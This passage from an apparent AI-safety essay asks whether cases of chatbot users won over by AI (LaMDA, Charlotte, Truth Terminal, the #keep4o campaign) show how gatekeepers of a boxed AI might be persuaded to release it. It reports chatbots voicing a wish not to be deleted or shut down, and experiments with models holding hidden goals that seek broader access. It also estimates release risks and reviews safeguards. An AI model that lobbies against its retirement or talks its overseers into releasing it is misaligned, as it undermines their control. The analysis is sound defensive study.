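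blaked usually regenerated a weak reply only a couple of times, which in this example would raise the chance of a striking one from 5% to 14%. He also rated the drafts and continued from whichever made most sense. One commenter noticed a subtler habit in a conversation he posted: when a reply was slightly off, he changed the subject. Another called this willing self-deception for the sake of the experience, and blaked agreed. Some of Charlotte's wit was therefore his own taste in replies.

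LaMDA did some of this selection itself. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* explains that it generated several replies, rated them and returned the highest-rated one. Google had trained it to rate replies using people's judgements of how sensible, specific, interesting and safe its replies were. This doesn't help the deflationary reading, because selection makes a system look better than it is only when somebody outside the system does the selecting. Everyone who talked to LaMDA got the benefit of its own selection, and a boxed system could work the same way.

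The researcher Andy Ayrey chose what a large audience saw from Truth Terminal, an openly available Llama model that he trained further on his own conversations with Claude and allowed to post on the social network X. In an interview, CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he described selecting branches of its output, finding "the salient parts" and working his way towards novelty. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, reports that Ayrey also filtered out racism and chose which posts it would reply to.

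In 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave Truth Terminal $50,000 in Bitcoin. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that he seemed amused by the bot's replies and called its terms "acceptable". Ayrey said that the bot's tweets were "its own" but that he checked them before posting. The model could therefore have written every tweet while Ayrey decided which ones other people saw. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, nevertheless called it an "autonomous chatbot" that generated its posts independently.

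We don't know how many drafts Ayrey rejected, so we can't tell from the grant how persuasive the model would have been without him. The investor may also have given the money because the bot amused him, not because it persuaded him.

An anonymous person later launched a cryptocurrency inspired by the posts, and the tokens Truth Terminal received made it a millionaire on paper. Lazar reports that the price plummeted when somebody took a spelling mistake as evidence that a human was writing the posts. Ayrey's role in choosing what to post had not deterred traders, but the idea of a human author evidently did.

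### How Lemoine assembled the interview

Lemoine wrote in his introduction to the published LaMDA interview that he and his collaborator had joined several chat sessions "into a single whole". He said they had edited their own prompts where needed for readability, "but never LaMDA's responses". The news site Futurism cited this editing as one reason not to take the transcript at face value.

Lemoine gave colleagues at Google a fuller account. The interview combined four conversations he had on 28 March 2022 with five his collaborator had two days later. They cut it mainly for length and sometimes changed the order of the exchanges. Where LaMDA had needed a prompt such as "continue", they joined its replies. He linked the full conversations so colleagues could check the result.

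Editing a question can change the meaning of the reply, even if the reply is unaltered. Lemoine assumed in one question that LaMDA wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and he marked that question as edited. A reader of the interview therefore can't tell exactly what LaMDA was answering when it wrote "Absolutely" and called itself a person. The passage about being turned off is more reliable, because he marked neither of his questions there as edited. But LaMDA had mentioned only a fear of being turned off, and it was Lemoine who asked whether that would be like death.

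Joining the sessions into one interview matters more than changing the wording. Lemoine told colleagues that LaMDA generated personas whose properties could vary between conversations, though some seemed fairly stable. He thought this was potentially among the most important things he and his collaborator had learned, and acknowledged that the interview omitted it. Readers saw a single character who wanted recognition throughout, though the nine original conversations may have contained several characters, some of whom wanted it less.

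Editing can't explain Lemoine's own belief, however, because he had read the conversations before he edited them. He was already an advocate during the interview, when he told LaMDA that the purpose was "to convince more engineers that you are a person".

### Which cases reach the press

Moltbook became famous within days for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a crustacean religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked for the origins of six such themes and found that none had begun with a clearly autonomous agent.

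Li's method relies on timing. The software behind the agents wakes each one at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the forum and perhaps post. An owner who tells an agent to post immediately breaks this rhythm. Li measured the irregularity of each account's posting by its coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

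An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, and one with gaps of one, one and ten hours scores above 1. Li counted scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest were unclear.

The themes of consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency all began with irregular accounts. Agents often wrote about "my human" because the forum's instructions suggested that they share something they had helped their human with that day. Li recounts that Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist.

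The percentages are less precise than they look, because an agent may post irregularly for technical reasons, and an owner who tells it to post may not have told it what to write. Li also found no link between when an account posts and either its promotional content or the characteristics of its owner's Twitter account.

The main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concludes that accounts operated by people came back first. But Li also explains a surge of regular accounts over the next few days by saying that they needed no reconnecting and so returned before the owners did. These explanations contradict each other, which weakens the check.

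Researchers disagree about how much human involvement to assume. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats Moltbook as a society with no human users taking part, whereas *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that some of the content may come from humans imitating agents. The warning seems right, because a security flaw had allowed people to post as any agent. Researchers who want an agent's own answers may also have to go through its owner. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), interviewers asked owners to pass four questions to their agents and return the replies unedited.

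Campaign groups can attract coverage in a similar way. Michael Samadi's group, the United Foundation for AI Rights, claims three human and seven AI members and considers itself the first AI-led rights group. Futurism's *Everybody Hurts* reports the group's claim that the AIs were the ones who wanted it formed. The AIs, with names such as Buzz, Aether and Maya, ran on GPT-4o. Such a chatbot ordinarily writes only when someone sends it a message, so a person presumably started the conversations and decided which requests to act on. Without the transcripts, we can't tell whether the chatbots proposed the group or agreed when someone suggested it.

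Journalists have little reason to write about a chatbot that shows no interest in its rights, and a group led by chatbots makes a better story than a man who campaigns for them. One group can also be the subject of many stories. The Guardian covered Samadi in 2025, and *Pazzi per l'Intelligenza artificiale* (Vinciguerra, 2026) presented the foundation to Italian readers a year later. Someone counting articles might mistake one persistent campaigner for a growing movement.

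### The people who did the choosing

Defenders of the susceptibility reading can accept nearly all of this. Curation weakens the evidence about a machine's skill, but the question about gatekeepers also concerns the people who were persuaded. Users who chose replies for themselves had seen the bad ones, and some still acted.

Ayrey said that Truth Terminal was so funny and sticky that it had talked him into doing things for it. It had told him that it didn't want to be deleted and felt sad when he turned it off. According to Lazar, he also planned to give it legal authority over its cryptocurrency wallet. Ayrey had more gatekeeping power than most people in these episodes, because he ran the model, read its output first and decided what got out. But he held tokens worth over $800,000, which gave him a reason to promote the bot whether or not it had persuaded him.

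A sceptic can answer that users' own selection still matters, because someone who keeps the best of twenty drafts reads far more persuasive text than the model usually writes, and might have been unmoved by its average reply. That is a fair point about the systems of 2022. But the user in the worked example has in effect been talking to a chatbot that gives a striking reply 64% of the time. If a later system writes that well at the first attempt, its users will get the same experience without selecting drafts. The later system would still have to guess what each reader finds striking, whereas blaked could judge that for himself.

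The objection weakens the cases of James and Biesma least. Both men read their own conversations as they happened, and the money they spent doesn't depend on which lines a reporter later quoted. Lemoine is still an example of a person moved by a chatbot, although his interview is a poor guide to how LaMDA usually talked. The users who campaigned for GPT-4o are also still examples, even if the model wrote some of their messages, because they knew it firsthand.

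We have only part of the record in Jonathan Gavalas's case. His father's lawyers chose which messages to quote, and the missing context could change our view of whether Gavalas or Gemini began the story, though it would matter less to the allegation that Gavalas drove to the airport with knives. We can learn little from Andreessen's grant about what a model could achieve without an operator, and even less from Moltbook's manifestos. Samadi's foundation is evidence that he was moved, but not that chatbots lead the foundation.

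Even a complete and honest transcript can't show how many people had similar conversations and did nothing. Unreported box games leave a similar gap in the evidence.

A gatekeeper would read a boxed system's replies firsthand, as the people in the surviving cases did. If the gatekeeper could also regenerate poor replies, they might come to judge the system by its best work, as blaked did. A laboratory could guard against this by keeping every draft and having a colleague read the ones the gatekeeper threw away.

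## The case that little was at stake and nothing could escape

Someone who is sincerely moved by a chatbot may still risk nothing by advocating for it. Signing a petition takes a minute and can't cause a disaster, whereas a gatekeeper may believe that releasing the system could. On this reading, we learn little about gatekeepers from people who defended a product they liked.

The advocates also had nothing they could have released. Even Andy Ayrey, who ran Truth Terminal, had built it from a model that anyone could already download.

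The campaign to keep GPT-4o is the best test of this argument because it is by far the largest of the episodes, and its supporters eventually asked for something close to a real release.

### Withdrawal and return in August 2025

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The release notes that Willison (2025) quoted the next day listed GPT-4o and seven other models for immediate retirement. ChatGPT would move people's existing conversations to the nearest version of GPT-5.

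Complaints filled Reddit within hours. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes some users whose working routines had broken and others who felt bereaved. A post with 10,000 upvotes credited GPT-4o with helping its author through anxiety and depression. Three days after the launch, Altman said that OpenAI would bring the model back and that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on for work had been a mistake. GPT-4o returned only for paying users. Fortune reports that OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it.

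In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Huiqian Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written during the protest between 6 and 14 August. About 13% expressed practical dependence, such as a business that relied on the model. About 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion, and 6.3% expressed both. Nearly 60% of the posts matched none of the study's ten categories.

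Lai also searched for phrases about losing a choice. Only 72 posts, or 5%, used the explicit ones, such as "no option" or "forced", but this is a severe undercount. When Lai compared the search with human readers' judgements, 58.3% of the posts it had flagged were correct, and it had found only 12.3% of those the readers flagged. The number the readers flagged must therefore have been about

72 × 0.583 ÷ 0.123 ≈ 341

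or 23% of all the posts. The same calculation gives about 45% if milder complaints count, such as a change "without warning". Losing a choice was therefore about as common a grievance as losing a companion, and possibly more common.

Posts that the search flagged for any loss of choice used the language of rights and consent more often than other posts (27.7% against 14.9%), but were not significantly more likely to express grief. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) later cited these figures as proof that people who lose a choice are twice as likely to join the resistance. The study can't show that, because it only included people who were already using the #keep4o hashtag.

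Only 381 accounts wrote the posts, and ten of those accounts wrote 28% of the total. The percentages therefore describe what a small, very active group posted in nine days. The millions of people who lost GPT-4o that week may have felt differently.

### Retirement in February 2026

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model the previous August because some subscribers needed time to move "key use cases" and preferred its warmth. It also said that newer models now had more of that warmth and that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day.

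The #keep4o movement objected that OpenAI's 0.1% was a share of some 800 million users, most of whom had free accounts and couldn't select GPT-4o at all. *Save GPT-4o*, a petition from that February, added that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5, so anyone who wanted the old model had to change back by hand. Both objections are reasonable. For example, if one user in twenty had been able to choose GPT-4o, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice.

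Even 0.1% of 800 million is 800,000 people. The largest petition asking OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available had 23,930 signatures by October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). That is about 3% of 800,000, and some signatories had probably stopped using the model or never used it daily. Wu counted 6,270 accounts that posted under the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026, which is less than 1% of 800,000. So most people who still chose GPT-4o every day apparently did nothing public to save it, although doing so would have taken almost no effort.

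Wu also sorted the reasons people gave. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason, 36.7% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 30.6% the model's style or the quality of its replies, 29.3% users' rights, and 28.2% the lack of an equivalent. A post could fall into two categories. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, so some may be in the wrong category.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the campaign as grief over a lost attachment and not a rational judgement about lost abilities. Both studies found plenty of grief, but also many people who objected to the quality of the replacement or to how OpenAI had treated its customers. Neither study separated people who wanted GPT-4o back for their own sake from people who thought they were protecting it. That difference matters for gatekeepers because a user who misses a companion can get it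 back only by campaigning, whereas a gatekeeper who has become fond of a boxed AI already talks to it every day. Releasing it might even end the relationship. Attachment would become a much stronger motive for release if the laboratory planned to shut the system down.

### The demand for the weights

OpenAI could meet the demands of August 2025 by putting GPT-4o back on the model menu. This gave the model no freedom it hadn't had since 2024, and OpenAI could withdraw it again at any time. The campaign came closest to asking for a boxed AI's release when it asked OpenAI to publish the weights, because OpenAI could never take them back.

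In early February 2026, *Save GPT-4o* asked OpenAI to release the model's weights under a licence for non-commercial research. The press release of 10 February asked for text-only weights, renewed access and a public apology, and threatened a mass cancellation of subscriptions. By October *Save GPT-4o* had 472 signatures, about one for every fifty on the petition to keep the model available. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the larger petition had started ten months earlier and another petition, *Open Source GPT-4o*, also asked for the weights. Still, far more people seem to have wanted access to the model than wanted it out of OpenAI's control.

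The retirement went ahead, and the campaign continued on a smaller scale. About thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 28 February, with hundreds of paper cranes. In May the #Keep4o Community (2026) proposed a paid tier with a daily usage limit and a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI would never update. This was again a request for a product, and it included a business case.

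In late July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. It argued that this would be safe because OpenAI's 2024 assessment had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. The same assessment had rated the model's text just inside the medium range for persuasion. Failing publication, the coalition wanted a promise not to delete the weights. On 7 October a long-standing supporter known as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI release the weights as an archive, without the training data or methods. 量子位 reports that OpenAI had not responded to any of this.

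OpenAI could have agreed to release the weights, as it has done for other models, including GPT-2 and the speech recogniser Whisper. It chose to keep them private throughout.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was removing the versions that outsiders could still use. When GPT-4o left ChatGPT, developers kept access through the API, the service that lets other companies' software send requests to OpenAI's models. Four days later OpenAI removed the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT, leaving only older, fixed versions. Batista (2026) confirms in *Fim de uma era* that the company switched off a group of old models on 23 October. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), the group included the original GPT-4o of May 2024.

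OpenAI is due to retire the last two fixed versions of the main model on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice on 14 October, a week after BlueBeba's proposal, though its policy is to give at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. The users who had rebuilt GPT-4o at home through the API will lose it then too.

Few people seem to have protested. In mid-November, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about the short notice had no replies. In other threads there, one user asked OpenAI to keep an old speech generator because "familiar voices matter", and another asked it to publish the weights of Sora 2, which makes videos. Neither product can hold a conversation, so neither could have persuaded the user to make the request. Since people ask for the weights even of a video generator, requests for GPT-4o's weights are weak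 evidence that a chatbot persuaded anyone.

The coalition's argument from a low risk rating also implied that a dangerous model should stay closed, which is the principle a gatekeeper is supposed to apply. But a boxed AI would presumably try to convince its gatekeeper that it was safe, and people who love a system may be poor judges of that. By the time of the press release, several families had sued OpenAI over harm they blamed on GPT-4o. The movement rejected descriptions of the model as emotionally dangerous and called them a harmful stigma. Its members' fondness for the model may have affected how they weighed the evidence, or they may have trusted their own good experiences, and a gatekeeper could make either mistake.

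### People who believed that the stakes were real

The argument that little was at stake fits petitioners much better than it fits people like Lemoine, who lost his job, and James, who spent money and deceived his wife.

It also matters little in these cases that nothing could have escaped. James believed he was freeing a mind. He was wrong about where the weights were kept, which made his plan harmless but did not make him less willing to carry it out. Evidence of what people can be talked into should be judged by what they thought they were doing, and by that standard James's case is better evidence than 23,930 signatures.

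Someone who sacrifices a lot for an AI may still be unwilling to endanger everyone else. Neither Lemoine nor James seems to have believed that the AI might do great harm once it was free. The lawsuit over Jonathan Gavalas's death describes him as a soldier on the AI's side who was ready to endanger strangers, not as someone who feared the AI. blaked feared advanced AI, but he only made plans, and he knew he couldn't release anything.

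So the reply refutes the claim that all these people had little at stake, but it doesn't refute a narrower one. None of them is known to have made a sacrifice to help free an AI while believing that its release could be a catastrophe. To let the AI out, a gatekeeper who understood the job would have to do that or first stop believing in the danger.

### Going round the gatekeeper

A system might not need to persuade its gatekeeper if its users could pressure the company into giving in. VentureBeat makes this argument about GPT-4o. People found the model supportive, so they used it more, grew loyal and defended it when OpenAI tried to retire it. From outside, the model seemed to be defending itself through them, though "not in the literal sense of agency".

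An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon took the campaign as evidence of the danger. In November 2025 roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon, then apologised for the wording but not the view. If a model is so good at pleasing people that they resist its retirement, a company may struggle to withdraw it even when it has good reasons.

The campaigners did aim at the people with the power to decide. Of the 598 replies among Lai's posts, 231 were addressed to Altman. An executive in that position may never have had a long conversation with the model, so training gatekeepers to resist persuasion would offer no protection. The executive can give way because of angry customers and cancelled subscriptions, without believing anything the chatbot has written.

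In August 2025 this pressure worked within three days, and GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. The delay did limited damage because the model was merely outdated, but six months could matter a great deal with a dangerous model. However, OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o to make way for a new product and had little reason to hold out against paying customers. We don't know how it would have responded to the same pressure if its own staff had warned that keeping the model was unsafe.

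OpenAI then kept to its retirement date in February 2026, even though Wu found that the number of posts peaked around that time, higher than in August. It has since closed one API version after another and conceded nothing on the weights. In August OpenAI had taken several models away overnight from people who used them for work. By February most of those people had moved on, leaving a smaller, more devoted group that could protest loudly but that OpenAI could lose without much harm. This change, rather than the volume of protest, probably explains why the company responded differently.

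The campaign did have one lasting effect. OpenAI wrote in January that the feedback about GPT-4o had "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company refused to keep the model but copied some of what people had liked about it. If, as Raymond Douglas argues, what spreads is a pattern and not a persona, this may have been a bigger success than keeping GPT-4o available for a few more months. But it didn't require GPT-4o to plan anything, only that OpenAI wanted to please its customers.

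There is also no evidence that GPT-4o sought the campaign. It apparently wrote many of the messages supporting its return, but a chatbot will write a letter of protest for anyone who asks. Private conversations in which it brought up its own retirement and proposed a petition would be much better evidence. Lai and Wu studied only public posts, so they would have missed any such conversations.

But according to the #keep4o movement, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions in the model's last weeks so that it would describe the move to a newer model as positive. If that is true, the protest peaked while the model was telling people to accept its retirement. The campaign then continued for at least eight months after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. Its members may have been acting on feelings that earlier conversations had produced, but they no longer needed the chatbot's encouragement.

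A company can make this kind of pressure easier to resist. Lai recommends giving people a planned ending, for example with archives or optional access to old models. According to 量子位, Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The GPT-4o coalition offered to settle for roughly the same thing, which requires no release.

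The indirect route also depends on having users. GPT-4o had hundreds of millions before anyone tried to retire it, but a system that has never left its box has no public to take its side. Only the staff who talk to it could campaign for it, and at least one OpenAI employee hoped GPT-4o would die.

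## Whether gatekeepers would behave as these users did

A laboratory might have a few dozen people talking to a boxed AI, whereas ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users by June 2026 (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). Even very rare behaviour is bound to turn up among that many people.

### Why a few extreme cases prove so little

If nobody could talk a trained gatekeeper into anything, and one ordinary user in ten million went to extremes for a chatbot, we would expect about a hundred cases. If gatekeepers were easy to persuade, and ordinary users were a hundred times more susceptible, we would expect about 10,000. At least one case is practically certain either way, so the likelihood ratio is practically 1, and learning that such cases exist should not change anyone's mind about gatekeepers.

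The number of cases would differ greatly between the two suppositions, but nobody has a reliable count. Even a perfect count would measure only how susceptible users are, and we would still have to work out how much gatekeepers resemble them.

A single case from a small and relevant group would be much more informative. Suppose 1,000 trained people each guard a boxed AI, and at least one lets it out. The chance of this is 63% if gatekeepers give in at a rate of 1 in 1,000, but 1% if the rate is 1 in 100,000. At least one release would therefore be about 64 times as likely at the higher rate. The useful evidence is how often people give in and what people in a gatekeeper's position do.

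### The best available rates

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of active users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI used "attachment" to mean something stronger than fondness, such as an exclusive bond that damages a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, the first group would include 1.2 million people and the second 560,000.

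These estimates are rough. OpenAI says that, as in testing for a rare disease, it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases. If its system wrongly flagged one unattached user in a thousand, two-thirds of the 0.15% would be false alarms. OpenAI also warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with these.

A few months later, Anthropic reported figures for Claude from conversations held in one week of December 2025. Users showed severe attachment in about one conversation in 1,200 and treated Claude as an absolute authority in about one in 3,900. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the conversation had changed what people believed or did. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief or acted on one, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. The researchers think the true rates are probably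 higher, because people who act on a chatbot's advice may never return to mention it.

These rates count conversations, not people, so we can't compare them directly with OpenAI's. Someone who talks to Claude every day has many chances to appear in them. OpenAI's own figures vary with the unit, since the signs of attachment appeared in 0.15% of users but only 0.03% of messages.

The subject of the conversation matters even more. Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. A lot of ordinary use is personal. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal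 problems. A gatekeeper who discussed only proofs and code with a boxed AI would avoid most of this risk. But the subject can change, as it did when Charlotte brought up its imprisonment during a conversation about philosophy.

None of these figures measures willingness to release an AI. Most people who are attached to a chatbot would presumably not break a rule for it, so 0.15% could be far too high as an estimate of that. It could also be far too low, because a gatekeeper who felt no attachment might still open the box if convinced that the system was safe. ChatGPT's users were also mostly talking to a system that wasn't trying to get out, and they had not been told to keep it in.

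### Twenty gatekeepers

We can still borrow the 0.15% as a supposition, to see how a small individual risk adds up across a team. Let p be the chance that a given gatekeeper yields at some point during the job, and n the number of gatekeepers. If any one of them can release the AI and their decisions are independent, then

P(at least one yields) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 20 gatekeepers independently has a probability p = 0.15% of releasing the AI, the chance that at least one does is about 3%. With p = 1.5%, it is about 26%, so a laboratory could face this risk even if each gatekeeper is 98.5% reliable.

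OpenAI's 0.15% also describes a single week, and the risk over a longer period could be higher. If every gatekeeper faced a fresh 0.15% risk each week, 20 of them would have about a 79% chance of at least one release in a year. That is probably too pessimistic, because mostly the same people are likely to be attached from one week to the next.

Requiring two people to agree helps a great deal if their failures are independent. The chance that at least two of the 20 yield is

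P(at least two yield) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

This is 0.04% when p is 0.15%, about seventy times lower than the chance that one yields. When p is 1.5%, it is 3.6%.

But failures probably aren't independent. Gatekeepers talk to the same system, have had the same training and may share blind spots, so an argument that works on one is more likely to work on another. Suppose the AI has an argument that can move gatekeepers in only one case out of 100, and that it then works on each of them with a probability of 15%. Each gatekeeper's overall risk is still 0.15%. The table compares this with independent failures. In the second row, the AI has such an argument in one case out of ten.

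| Average risk per gatekeeper | One can release; independent | Two must agree; independent | One can release; correlated | Two must agree; correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 3.0% | 0.04% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 1.5% | 26% | 3.6% | 9.6% | 8.2% |

Correlation lowers the risk when any one gatekeeper can open the box alone, because the failures cluster in the few cases where the AI has a good argument. When two people must agree, correlation raises the risk about twentyfold in the first row and more than doubles it in the second. In this example, requiring a second signature adds very little protection. A laboratory that relies on a second signature should choose someone who differs from the first gatekeeper, preferably someone who has never talked to the AI and has other sources of information about it besides the first gatekeeper.

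### Screening and experience

A laboratory could refuse to hire people in crisis. That would help, since Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with vulnerable users were more likely to show signs of changed beliefs or regretted actions. But people's circumstances change after they are hired. For example, blaked had recently left a relationship when he started talking to Charlotte, which an interview a year earlier could not have revealed.

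In the same research, among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, signs that the user had been affected were most strongly associated with attachment to the AI and with treating it as an authority. Both show up in what a person types, so a supervisor could look for them by reading a gatekeeper's messages every week. That would probably be more useful screening than a questionnaire before the job started. The association doesn't prove that attachment caused the harm, but attachment can be a warning sign even if it didn't.

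Experience with the system might help too. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that models out-persuaded people who were paid to persuade, but that over repeated interactions participants complied less once they had seen that the AI was unreliable. A gatekeeper who has caught the system in several lies should be harder to fool. But this protection depends on catching the lies, and a system that gave correct answers for a year would teach its gatekeeper to trust it.

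### Warnings and labels

Unlike most users, a gatekeeper would know from the start that the AI might try to persuade them. Several experiments have tested whether knowing this helps people resist.

In Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model instructed to change their minds. Some of them first read a short warning that such models can sound confident, can be prompted to persuade, and may present information selectively. Without the warning, people moved an average of 8.4 points towards the model's side on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced that shift by about 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). It had no significant effect on people's general trust in AI.

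One group also learned which side the model would take, and this made no significant difference. A gatekeeper is in the same position, since everyone knows that a boxed AI would argue for its release if it wanted to leave. Knowing this may help less than one would expect, although this half of the research had only 1,216 participants and could have missed a moderate effect.

Warnings did much less in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 keen readers choose an e-book to keep, and secretly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Readers chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when they used an ordinary search page, and 61.2% of the time when they used a chatbot instructed to push those books. When the researchers told chatbot users about the promotion in advance and labelled each promoted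 book "Sponsored", users still chose one 55.5% of the time, which was not significantly lower than the rate without warnings.

Motive may explain why the results differ. Someone choosing a free book has little reason to avoid a sponsored one, which may be just as good, whereas people usually want to keep their political opinions. People who are warned that someone is trying to influence them still need a reason to resist. A gatekeeper who believes that release could be a catastrophe has a very strong reason, but one who has stopped believing it is more like the person choosing a book.

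Telling people only that an AI wrote something seems to protect them even less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, labeled as the work of an AI or a human expert, or not labeled at all. The messages shifted opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on the size of the shift. Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as an AI's. In another, people preferred a model's legal advice to a lawyer's only when they didn't know the source. The survey also describes messages tailored to the reader's personality, which lost little of their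 effect when readers knew an AI had written them.

A gatekeeper would learn nothing new from a label. The warnings that worked described the model's purpose and methods, so a laboratory's training would have to cover these. The effect of the training would also have to last, because these experiments tested people minutes after a warning, while a gatekeeper might have been warned two years earlier. Even after years of studying AI safety, blaked still wanted to help Charlotte.

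A reminder during the conversation may work better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked a model with a harmful hidden objective for advice. For some of them, the chat window named the manipulative tactics in the model's replies as they appeared and explained what hidden incentive the tactics might serve. These people's beliefs shifted 78% less towards the model's objective than those of people who saw an ordinary chat.

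When the researchers tested an early version on 12 volunteers, most ignored a side panel that listed every tactic so far, because it contained too much. They paid more attention to short tags under individual messages, and had little interest in the explanations when the manipulation was already obvious. A laboratory that built such a tool for gatekeepers would want it to show comments rarely and point out things they hadn't noticed. The laboratory would also not know the boxed AI's objective, whereas the researchers knew their model's objective because they had assigned it.

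We can't convert these percentages directly into releases. If a warning halved each gatekeeper's risk of opening the box from 1.5% to 0.75%, the chance that at least one of 20 would open it would fall from 26% to 14%. But a warning that halves a change of opinion may not halve that risk. A gatekeeper probably opens the box only if their doubts about keeping it closed pass some threshold. A modest protection might therefore prevent nearly every release if the AI would otherwise have pushed most gatekeepers just past that threshold, but almost none if it would have pushed them far past it.

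### Colleagues and shorter hours

James and Brooks both recovered with help from outside the conversation, and a gatekeeper's colleagues could routinely provide such help. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a version in which the colleague was another model. They asked 120 people to make four decisions after discussing each with an AI: which candidate to hire, which business plan to present, which fund to invest in, and how much access to give a coding assistant. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal.

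When people decided alone, they made the decision that served the AI's hidden goal 65.4% of the time. For half the participants, a second model read the conversation and sent them private advice, which they could ignore. With this adviser, the figure fell to 30.4%. The adviser was a weaker model than the one it monitored, which is encouraging for efforts to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

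The decision about access is the closest of the four to opening a box. The coding assistant was supposed to help build a simple website, but its hidden goal was to get permission to read and change everything in the person's home folder. The adviser reduced its success rate by 39 percentage points. It also made people warier of an honest assistant that had a good reason to ask for a folder. They usually offered that assistant narrower access, such as a single file, instead of refusing, which would be a good habit in a gatekeeper.

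Even so, these people gave in far more often than the 1.5% in the calculation, and nearly a third of the decisions went the AI's way despite the adviser. They were untrained, paid volunteers who had no reason to suspect that the AI was hostile, and a bad decision had few or no consequences for them. The 65.4% therefore can't serve as an estimate for gatekeepers, but it does show that for some decisions the relevant rate among untrained people is in the tens of per cent, whereas the rates of attachment are fractions of one per cent.

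A human colleague who read the whole conversation might be persuaded along with the gatekeeper, so their failures would again be correlated. Reading only a summary or the gatekeeper's requests would be safer, but the colleague would notice less.

Shorter hours might limit attachment, since in the trial by Kirk and colleagues a warm model changed people's beliefs over weeks and not in a single conversation. But persuasion by argument can be much faster, since the political discussions in Orchinik and Rand's experiments needed only three exchanges. Gatekeepers can also keep thinking about the AI at home after a shift ends. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) makes this point about an AI sent by aliens and run in a sealed computer on the moon. It argues that even under military discipline, the people who examined the AI would go home with their own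 feelings about it. The paper concludes that boxes are useless, but this point doesn't support so strong a conclusion, since people who work in prisons and hospitals also take their feelings home and mostly still follow the rules the next day.

*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) concluded from the role-play games that beyond some level of intelligence, nobody should hold a two-way conversation with an untrusted system. It would be much harder for the system to get to know a gatekeeper who could read its answers but not reply, though the laboratory would lose much of the system's usefulness.

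### What Lemoine adds

Blake Lemoine came closer to having a gatekeeper's job than anyone else who acted on a chatbot's behalf. According to *Artificial Influence* (2023), he was assigned to find out whether LaMDA used discriminatory language. So at least one person whose job was to examine a model critically became its advocate.

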